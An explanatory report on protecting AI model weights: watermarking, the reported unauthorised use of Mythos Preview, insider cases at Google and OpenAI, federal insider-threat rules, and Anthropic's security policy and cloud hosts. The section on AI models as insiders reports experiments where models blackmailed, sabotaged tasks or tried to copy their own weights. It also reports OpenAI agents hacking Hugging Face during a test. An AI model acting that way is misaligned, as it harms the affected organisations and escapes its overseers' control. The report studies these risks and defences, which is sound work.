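Each column of W₁ belongs to one artificial neuron, and the row of W₂ in the same position passes on that neuron's result. The terms b₁ and b₂ are constants, also learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the developer shuffles the columns of W₁, the entries of b₁ and the rows of W₂ in the same way, each neuron still computes the same result and the output does not change. A block with three neurons has six possible orders, enough to tell six recipients apart, and real blocks have thousands of neurons.

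To mark a copy, the developer picks 256 possible orders for each block, and one byte of the recipient's identifier selects which order to use. A model with 32 layers and two such choices per layer carries a 64-byte identifier. When a suspicious file appears, the developer applies each of the 256 orders to its own original and checks which result is closest to the file. Repeating this for all 64 choices recovers the identifier, which the developer looks up in its list of recipients.

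The mark survives a good deal of ordinary processing. Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and recovered every byte after setting half of the weights to zero, and again after fine-tuning, though they fine-tuned only one marked copy. When they cut the weights to three bits each, a fast extraction method recovered 72 per cent of the bytes, while the full method, which took about 20 minutes, recovered all of them. Half the bytes are enough to identify a copy, because the probability of that many matching by chance is below one in 10⁶⁰. Shuffling a 70-billion-parameter model takes less than 40 seconds.

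One commenter on Hugging Face asked whether the person who leaked Miqu had escaped the watermark by quantising the model. Quantising would not have let the leaker escape a watermark of this kind.

But a recipient who knows the method can defeat it by shuffling the weights again, which, like the developer's shuffle, leaves the model's answers unchanged. The developer could then still recognise the file as an unauthorised copy of its model, but couldn't tell whose copy it was. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) tries to close this gap by basing the mark on a product of weight tables that such shuffles don't change.

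#### When the weights are hidden, or recipients work together

All these methods require the leaked file. If someone runs a stolen model behind an online service, the developer can see only its answers. The developer can prepare for this by training each copy to give secret, unusual replies to certain questions, and later putting those questions to the service. But *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* points out that fine-tuning or quantisation often removes these trained replies, and that an operator can filter out odd ones. The paper proposes spreading a faint statistical pattern through all of the model's answers of some broad kind, such as those in French.

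Recipients who pool their copies are harder to identify. If no two copies share a secret question, the group can put every query to several copies and refuse to answer whenever the replies differ. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a defence in which the developer randomly chooses which copies get each secret question, so that the copies overlap in ways the group cannot predict. With enough questions, the developer can identify at least one member of the group. In one case, the researchers calculated that each copy would need about 500 questions on average.

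A group can also average its copies into a single model. *BlackCATT* (2026) studies this attack in federated learning, where several parties train a model together and each keeps a copy. Simply giving each copy its own mark was not enough to catch the group. The paper's improved marks held up better. Attackers who pruned the merged model heavily escaped more often, but the model also became less accurate at its main task.

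#### What the developer gains from a mark

According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), a watermark can help the owner of a stolen model recognise it in circulation, work out where and when it leaked, and take legal action. The paper's own watermark took a tenth of a second to compute and survived fine-tuning, but the paper did not test it against deliberate removal.

For a developer with many partners, finding the source is probably the most valuable of these, because it shows which partner to investigate and which copies to stop supplying. The threat of discovery may also deter a recipient who plans to leak. But a mark cannot recall a leaked file, and it identifies only the organisation that received the copy. The partner needs its own access logs to work out which employee released the file, or whether it was stolen in a break-in.

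### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, which instead gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and around 40 other organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic offered them $100 million in usage credits. It wanted defenders to have a head start before attackers obtained similar models.

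Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source. It also saw screenshots and a live demonstration, so the claim that the group's members could use the model is better supported than the account of how they got in.

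According to that account, one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and had legitimate credentials for the work. The group used those credentials and guessed the model's online address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI, helped the group find the address. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

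The group reportedly avoided cyberattacks and gave the model harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. Its members described themselves as curious, while SiliconANGLE reported that they avoided offensive tasks to escape detection, and both explanations may be true.

Anthropic confirmed much less, saying that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its third-party vendor environments and had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company added that it works with a small number of vendors to develop its models. In its statement, Anthropic did not mention the contractor's credentials, the guessed address or the Mercor data, or say whether it had noticed the group before Bloomberg did.

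All of these accounts describe people sending requests to a hosted model, and none reports that anyone copied its weights. On the available evidence, this was unauthorised use, not weight theft. Headlines that called the model "leaked" obscured this difference.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the system accepted a valid login without checking whether that person was entitled to use that model. Keeping an address secret offers little protection once outsiders can work out the naming pattern. The missing controls were a separate permission for each person and each model, and monitoring that would detect several people using a contractor's account. The contractor's employee also counts as an insider under CISA's definition. Vendors can fail in other ways too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's models reaching the internet to a misconfigured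 third-party test environment.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak had been inevitable. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also claimed that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was that a Discord group had done so.

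### Licences and the ability to end access

| | LLaMA | Miqu | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the weights | Meta and every recipient who downloaded them | Mistral and at least one customer | Anthropic or a host acting for it, as far as the reports show |
| Who could copy them | Any recipient, and then the public | Staff at the customer, and then the public | Not the group, as far as the reports show |
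| Rules for authorised users | Non-commercial research licence | Unpublished | Defensive security work for Glasswing partners; the vendor's terms are unpublished |
| Could the developer end access? | No | No | Yes |

A licence binds only the people who accept it, so Meta could hold an approved researcher to the terms but not someone who fetched the torrent from 4chan. Meta could use only general law, such as copyright, against that person, and only where it could find the copy. This worked against a GitHub repository because GitHub cooperated, but it could not work against copies on thousands of private hard drives. Harsher contract penalties might have made Mistral's customer more careful, but they would not have bound the people who downloaded Miqu either.

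A developer that hosts its model can cut off an unauthorised user without his consent and without identifying him. Anthropic could disable the contractor's account, change the model's address or withdraw the model altogether. The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* recounts that Anthropic withdrew its most capable models worldwide in June 2026 for an unrelated reason, after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to them. Meta could not have complied with such an order for LLaMA after 3 March 2023. The same power worries legitimate customers, who can lose a model overnight through no fault of their own.

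A developer still has to notice an intruder before it can act. The Mythos group had reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Closing an account also does not recover the answers the model has already given. The group apparently used the model to make some simple websites, but an attacker with the same access could have obtained a list of unpatched software flaws, which would have stayed useful until someone fixed the flaws.

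## Insiders at AI companies and the rules on insider threats

The person who leaked Miqu worked for one of Mistral's customers, but a developer's own staff can take its secrets too. Federal prosecutors in San Francisco have brought two cases against engineers at AI companies. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording conversations and awaits trial. The charges in both cases concern confidential information other than model weights.

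### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where the company trains large AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of it to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer. The number of files is less clear. Prosecutors cited more than 500 at the trial, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, but their 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

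The documents described Google's own AI chips, its graphics processor systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The US Department of Justice did not list model weights among the stolen secrets. A rival with these documents would have learned a good deal about building a computer to train large models, but would still have had to train the models itself.

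Ding had business interests in China while he was copying the files. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither company and, while in China promoting Zhisuan, had an intern use his Google badge several times so that he would appear to be at the office.

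The US Department of Justice's statement on the verdict did not explain how the copying was discovered. The dates suggest that the discovery came late. Ding's uploads continued for most of a year, and the files were still in his account when he downloaded them more than seven months later. A grand jury first indicted him in March 2024.

On 29 January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which also requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of espionage because prosecutors had not proved that he had such knowledge or intent when he was copying the files (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Some of the prosecution's evidence came from after that period, such as Ding's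 late 2023 application to a Chinese government talent programme.

Ding's convictions for stealing trade secrets stand, but he is not now convicted of espionage. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities with ties to Ding. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

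### The recording device at OpenAI

The FBI arrested Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident, on 9 October 2026. He had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. No court has yet tested the government's account of what he did.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), company staff found an audio recorder around 30 September, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there since about 28 September. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to use the room or attend meetings there. He faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years.

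Prosecutors also rely on his alleged searches. Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026) reports that he allegedly asked an internal productivity tool about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives were. The FBI says he made such searches for about a month, until 16 September. He also allegedly asked about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. Investigators found that a chatbot account they associate with his spouse contained questions about building and customising an audio recorder.

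In November prosecutors also said that Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government, according to a Financial Times report cited in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) adds that he allegedly used AI to make transcripts, uploaded some recordings to Dropbox and photographed a confidential partnership document. The recordings of OpenAI meetings reportedly span about three weeks of September. If OpenAI's date for the device is right, most of them came from another recorder or from an earlier visit to the room.

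Prosecutors and the defence dispute Alfozan's motive. Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and that Alfozan had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyer answered that he had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. In the same filing, prosecutors left open whether he wanted to help a foreign government, improve his own business prospects, or both. The defence describes him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

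The government has not settled on how serious the case is. In October it warned that more serious charges might follow. In mid-November prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence of spying, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. A week later one of them told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on the engineer's computer, as The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports. The two statements are compatible, since an engineer may possess a trade secret without having stolen it, but the discovery means another charge is still possible.

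At that hearing, on 24 November, Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. Prosecutors have since asked a judge to return Alfozan to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that the court has set the trial for 20 January 2027. The defence plans to seek a delay.

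OpenAI said at the time of the arrest that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. This was the company's own finding, and the FBI was still investigating. Protecting the weights would not, however, prevent a microphone in a meeting room from recording research plans and business talks.

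### How much OpenAI's staff could see

Several people familiar with OpenAI's practices consider the company's internal access too broad. In a Reuters report published by The Indian Express, five of them described complaints that employees had made to senior leaders and the board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Most of OpenAI's code was in a single repository, or monorepo, and anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The five also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and on Slack, a workplace chat service. Three people said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the isolated environments where researchers test new models.

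The sheer size of the monorepo may once have put off thieves. AI agents can now search that much code quickly.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, that it now reviews internal tools regularly, and that the monorepo does not contain model weights. One of the five agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another source said that a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

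The reply about weights addresses the most serious concern, but broad access to code still carries risks. Code can reveal a model's architecture, which a thief needs to run stolen weights. Broad access also makes a break-in from outside more damaging, because an intruder who takes over one employee's account can read whatever that employee can read. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there reached internal systems, including the monorepo. After an earlier intruder took details of GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI said that he had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If so, every employee could have read those details.

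Tighter access slows research down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. The five sources are anonymous and some of their complaints concern past practice, so their accounts are weak evidence about OpenAI's current controls.

### The government's rules on insider threats

The US government has had detailed rules on insiders for more than a decade. President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after WikiLeaks had published large numbers of classified documents. The order requires every federal agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. It also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, which drafted minimum standards for these programmes. Obama issued the standards in November 2012.

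A separate regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, sets similar duties for cleared contractors, the companies the government has approved to handle classified information.

| Duty | Federal agencies, under the 2012 standards | Cleared contractors, under Part 117 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible official | A senior official runs the programme and reports to the head of the agency every year | A senior official with a security clearance runs the programme |
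| Combining information | Programme staff can consult security, personnel, counterintelligence and network records | The company gathers and assesses information from across its departments |
| Training | Cleared employees, within 30 days of starting work or gaining access, and then every year | Cleared employees, before they gain access and then every year |
| Monitoring of user activity | On classified networks | On classified systems |
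| Reporting | Employees have a channel for raising concerns, and the agency refers serious cases to investigators | The company reports worrying information about cleared employees to the agency that oversees it, and suspected espionage or sabotage to the FBI as well |

None of these rules binds a private AI laboratory that does no classified work. The executive order and the 2012 standards apply to government agencies, and Part 117 applies to a company only once it enters the clearance system. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure weights against insiders, but it does not prescribe a programme of this kind. A laboratory can voluntarily follow the federal rules or the similar measures in RAND's SL3.

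A classified contract would only partly change this. The duties in Part 117 centre on classified information and the people cleared to see it, so a company could meet all of them on one isolated network while keeping its commercial weights on ordinary servers under its own rules. The government also grants clearances only to US citizens, with rare exceptions for limited access. Ding and Alfozan were both permanent residents, so even a cleared contractor would not normally have had to train and monitor them.

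### What the measures would have caught

The federal measures could have worked in these cases only if Google and OpenAI had applied them to all staff and all sensitive systems.

User activity monitoring fits the Ding case best. It is meant to detect an employee sending hundreds of confidential files to a personal account over many months, as Ding did, and an alert in the summer of 2022 could have stopped most of the loss. The monitoring would have had to track which documents he was moving. An egress limit designed for weights would not have helped, because two thousand pages take up a tiny fraction of the space of a large model.

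In the Alfozan case, monitoring could have logged the alleged searches but could not have detected the recorder. Employees often look up meeting rooms, so the searches look suspicious mainly to someone who already knows about the device. An alert in August would probably not have helped. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI found the recorder during a routine check, but the duties in the table do not include inspecting meeting rooms. The company said it then used its own AI models to identify the person responsible.

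A responsible official with access to several kinds of records might have found Ding sooner. The door system recorded his badge being used to enter the office while he was in China. Travel records or the location of his computer could have exposed the mismatch, but only if one person was allowed to compare them with the door records. In Alfozan's case, the official could have compared the alleged searches with the camera footage. Together they would have been a stronger warning than either alone, although someone would still have needed a reason to review the footage.

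Training is more useful for colleagues than for a person who has decided to steal, whose mind it rarely changes. The intern who used Ding's badge may have thought it a harmless favour, but someone trained to recognise the request as a warning sign could have refused and told the security team. The public account of the Alfozan case does not suggest that any colleague saw a comparable warning sign.

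Reporting duties depend partly on employees' honesty. A rule requiring employees to disclose outside jobs and companies would have obliged Ding to tell Google about both Chinese firms. He could have ignored it, but the rule would still have let Google withdraw his access as soon as it learned of either firm, without first proving a theft. A similar rule on recruitment by foreign officials would have covered Alfozan's alleged contact with the Saudi royal. A rule requiring reports to the authorities would have made little difference at OpenAI, which took the matter to the FBI without such a rule.

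### Privacy, distrust and nationality

Monitoring that could catch a thief also records the work of everyone else. If a company has 5,000 employees, one of whom is stealing, and its system wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it will flag about 50 innocent people along with the thief. Investigators may then read those people's messages, and some of them will find out.

The 2012 standards offer some protection against this. Agencies must train programme staff in privacy and civil-liberties law, and cleared employees sign an agreement acknowledging that the agency may monitor them. A private laboratory that copies the monitoring would have to adopt the safeguards as well. It would also need to decide what the monitoring may cover. Some of the evidence against Alfozan comes from an account associated with his spouse, and an employer has no general right to search the accounts of its employees'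 families.

Distrust is harder to measure. AI laboratories grew out of academic research, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open internal culture because it attracts staff and helps ideas spread. Strict controls on information and strict enforcement both put that openness at risk. On the day of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers in a separate matter for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers published a letter about the circumstances and objected to how abruptly the company had acted. Whoever was right, their colleagues learned that they could lose their jobs over a mistake with information. That may make them more careful but also slower to report their own mistakes.

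Suspicion does not fall equally on all staff. The US Department of Justice began the headline of its announcement with "Saudi National", although the charge has nothing to do with nationality. In The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'* (2026), Alfozan's lawyer William Pernik objects that where someone was born "is not evidence of anything". Alfozan was reportedly OpenAI's only Saudi employee, so extra screening of Saudi staff would have meant watching one man because of his passport. It would also have missed anyone of another nationality recruited by a foreign government.

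Prosecutors can reply that states do recruit their own citizens inside technology companies. In 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics, and a second man accused in the case left the country before prosecutors could charge him. Companies therefore have reason to take approaches from foreign officials seriously, and they can do so without sorting staff by origin if they require everyone to disclose outside companies, job offers from governments and paid travel. Ding's undisclosed businesses would have broken such a rule whatever his nationality.

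### AI models as insiders

Alfozan allegedly put his questions to an AI tool that could search OpenAI's internal documents. Such a tool has its own authorised access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, June 2026) argues that government agencies and contractors should treat the AI models they use in sensitive work as potential insiders. Three of the paper's four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

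They start from the task force's definition of an insider threat, which, like NIST's, includes unwitting harm to US security. Models already have the authorised access that the definition requires. Models run on the Department of War's classified networks. The department's GenAI.mil platform also has more than 1.3 million users, who can build agents that work with sensitive unclassified data.

Models can also do harm. In experiments, some have secretly passed information to outsiders, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks or tried to copy their own weights to another system (self-exfiltration). A model that succeeded at self-exfiltration would be the insider in a theft of weights. The definition also covers ordinary mistakes by models, such as giving restricted information to someone who should not see it.

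Pistillo and colleagues identify a gap in the wording of the existing rules. Most define an insider as "a person", and Part 117 refers to "personnel", so an agency can comply in full without ever checking what its models do. They recommend testing each model under adversarial conditions that resemble its job, monitoring it continuously so that staff can block harmful actions, and adding controls that limit the damage if it evades the tests and monitoring. Agencies should also decide in advance which behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access.

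A gap in the insider rules does not leave AI models uncontrolled, because catalogues such as NIST SP 800-53 require access limits and logs whether a human or a program is acting. But access controls mostly check whether an account has permission to do something. Insider programmes exist for cases where someone with permission does harm anyway, and an AI agent can do that as easily as an employee can.

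There is little evidence that models will do such things in ordinary use. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in a contrived experiment may not do so when deployed, and they cite only occasional incidents outside the laboratory. A more serious incident followed later that summer, when OpenAI agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The agents were insiders at OpenAI but not at Hugging Face, which had given them no access.

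The remedies for insider threats work differently for models than for people, so the claim that the two risks are "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far. Background checks look for debts, grievances and foreign ties, and a model has none of these. Judge Chhabria cited the need to deter others when he sentenced Ding, but the prospect of prison cannot deter a model.

AI models are much easier to test than people. Before giving a model access, an agency can run it through thousands of staged situations and reset it after each one, which it can't do with a job applicant, although the model may still behave differently in real work. The agency can also log everything the model does without the privacy concerns of monitoring an employee, though the logs will contain the work of the people who use the model.

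A disloyal engineer is usually one person among many, whereas an agency may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same flaw. This weakens two-party authorisation, because a copy that reviews a change proposed by another copy may well repeat its mistake. The approval should therefore come from a person or at least from a different model.

Finally, a model has only the access someone gave it. If it exposes restricted files, the person who connected it to those files shares the blame, and calling the model an insider can draw attention away from that person's decision. The simplest precaution is to let the model open only the files it needs for the task and to withdraw the permission afterwards. Engineers would find such limits hard to work under, but applying them to a model doesn't raise the same concerns about careers and morale.

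## Developers' own security commitments and their outside hosts

Outside classified work, the main public account of how an AI company protects its weights is usually a policy the company wrote itself. Anthropic is a useful case because it has described its controls in some detail and logged each change to its promises. It also runs Claude on machines owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the value of its policy depends partly on whether the promises cover those companies' staff.

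### Which attackers Anthropic's standard covers

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the policy was built on if-then commitments, under which the company would add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and their numbers do not correspond one-to-one with RAND's SL1 to SL5.

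Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, which concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that Opus 4 had done so. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards, which include filters against misuse and a security standard for weights. The standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and specifies which attackers this includes.

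| Kind of attacker | Covered by ASL-3 | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and activists | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist groups | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws |
| Companies | Corporate espionage teams | None named |
| States | Broad campaigns that do not single out Anthropic | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
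| Insiders | "Basic" insiders | "Sophisticated" insiders, and any insider whom a state has compromised |

ASL-3's labels for insiders are misleading because they depend on access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process weights, while a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request temporary access. An expert hacker in the sales department would therefore count as a basic insider. ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, who are the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop them too, so ASL-3 is a weaker commitment on insiders, although it uses several of the same controls.

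Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of the policy. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Because the change came days before the launch of Opus 4, some critics suspected that the company could not meet the old wording. Public information does not show whether they were right.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the company's reasons in its changelog. The weapons threat it had in mind involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards) is more likely to cause than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic believes they hardly affect the risk. For models that speed up AI research, the company was more worried about sabotage by the model itself.

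The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, but the small number of possible thieves offers limited reassurance because a single leak can put the model weights on a public website, as happened with LLaMA. Anthropic could not patch such a leak the way it can patch a jailbreak.

### How the controls work

Anthropic says it added more than 100 controls for ASL-3 to address six routes of attack: employees' devices, suppliers, physical intrusion, cloud systems, the misuse of limited access to gain more, and the final removal of data.

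Two-party authorisation applies to anyone who needs access to the weights, including people the standard does not formally cover as threats. The employee proves her identity with a physical security key and writes a justification, and a second person must approve the request when she makes it. The permission expires automatically, so nobody keeps access that only an old project required. The security team also has fewer legitimate sessions to watch.

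A colleague may still approve a plausible request from a thief, who then has a working session. The egress limit is meant to slow the transfer of weights so that monitoring can detect and block it. In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and experimental, and it did not publish the cap. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. Anthropic said that setting them had already been useful because engineers first had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why.

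Employees' computers at Anthropic run only approved programs, which blocks much ordinary malware. Engineers must sign their code changes cryptographically, and changes to security systems may need extra reviewers. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, mainly to less sensitive files. Its October 2024 plans also described decoys, including fake model weights that no legitimate user would have a reason to open.

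When Anthropic activated the standard, about 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, within its target of 5 to 10 per cent. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design and suggested improvements. The company acknowledged that its controls had exceptions and bypasses that it still needed to reduce.

### What version 3 changed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It argued that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

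The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the company:

- maintains its ASL-3 protections, or equally strong ones, for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons;
- publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which describes its security measures and any notable departure from those it described before;
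- keeps a public roadmap of security goals, which it calls "not hard commitments";
- pays an outside party about once a year to check that it followed the policy's main procedures.

Anthropic's more demanding security targets appear only among its recommendations. It recommends protection roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. For the latter, it also recommends guarding against malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to these measures unilaterally. It would delay development to contain the risk if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, or if all its competitors had strong protections and it needed time to match them.

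Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the policy leaves almost no meaningful commitment about releasing models, because the company promises a good argument for safety and then judges the argument itself. The policy does promise outside review, but it requires a full review only when a report on a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold is heavily redacted, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, requests one. The yearly check covers procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published every report on time without judging whether its weights were safe.

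Anthropic's argument about competition also fits weight security less well than it fits pauses in development, because a company can secure its weights without withdrawing a product. Strict security does slow research, and Anthropic has been measuring by how much. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a prototype of the company's main workflows under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built test environments and planned to move some systems that run models into isolation soon, but it had postponed the project's physical security work.

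Anthropic's current roadmap is broader. The company aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. By January 2027 it wants to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI models. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building its own.

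### Claude on other companies' machines

Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services. The cloud company owns the building and the machines, and its staff can physically access the machines regardless of the contract's terms on who may use the weights.

One sentence in Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required the company to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic said such partners must have equivalent controls, including role-based access, code review by several people, audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders. The list, which may be incomplete, does not mention egress limits, the control Anthropic considered most distinctive in its own systems.

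In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published a post there titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, arguing that the company was breaking its policy. He noted that ASL-3 covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for teams at Anthropic's hosts. Claude was available in many of the hosts' regions, so he inferred that copies of the weights were in many ordinary data centres. A senior host executive who wanted the weights could order changes to the access logs, or have a new copy of Claude started on a machine of his choosing. A competent team with unlimited physical access to that machine could then read the weights from its memory.

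Habryka did not claim that anyone had done this. He guessed there was a 6 per cent chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, thought this far too high. He replied on X that the theft would probably be a felony and that getting caught would harm Microsoft more than any gain could justify. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose managers had cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain.

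Two people at Anthropic answered Habryka. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 to every cloud environment without exception. By Habryka's account, Clinton later added that the May 2025 policy change on sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky said directly that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He counted a partner's staff with authorised access as insiders, citing CISA's guide, which does include outside vendors. He also thought that at that stage the standard needed to stop small groups of terrorists, and that a cloud executive stealing the weights would add little to that risk.

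These replies are consistent, because Anthropic could apply its standard on every machine and still offer no protection against a host's executives if the standard excludes them. But Habryka's reading fits the text better. The footnote defining the two kinds of insider is attached to the words "internal employees", and corporate espionage teams are listed separately among the covered attackers. CISA's broad definition of an insider shows only that Anthropic could have chosen a wider meaning.

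The definition also left unclear how many people it excluded. It referred to access to "systems that process model weights", which could mean anyone able to log in to such a machine or physically reach it. Habryka estimated that this reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, where he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky told Habryka that he had understood the phrase more narrowly, to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy used different words. On that reading, a data-centre technician without such authorisation is still an attacker whom Anthropic promises to stop. Karnofsky believed that the company met the standard against such people, though he had not checked all the details.

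Outsiders cannot tell which side is right about the security because Anthropic does not discuss its arrangements with particular hosts. It has good reason to keep some details from attackers, but the public has only Anthropic's assurance and an inference its critics drew from a list of cloud regions.

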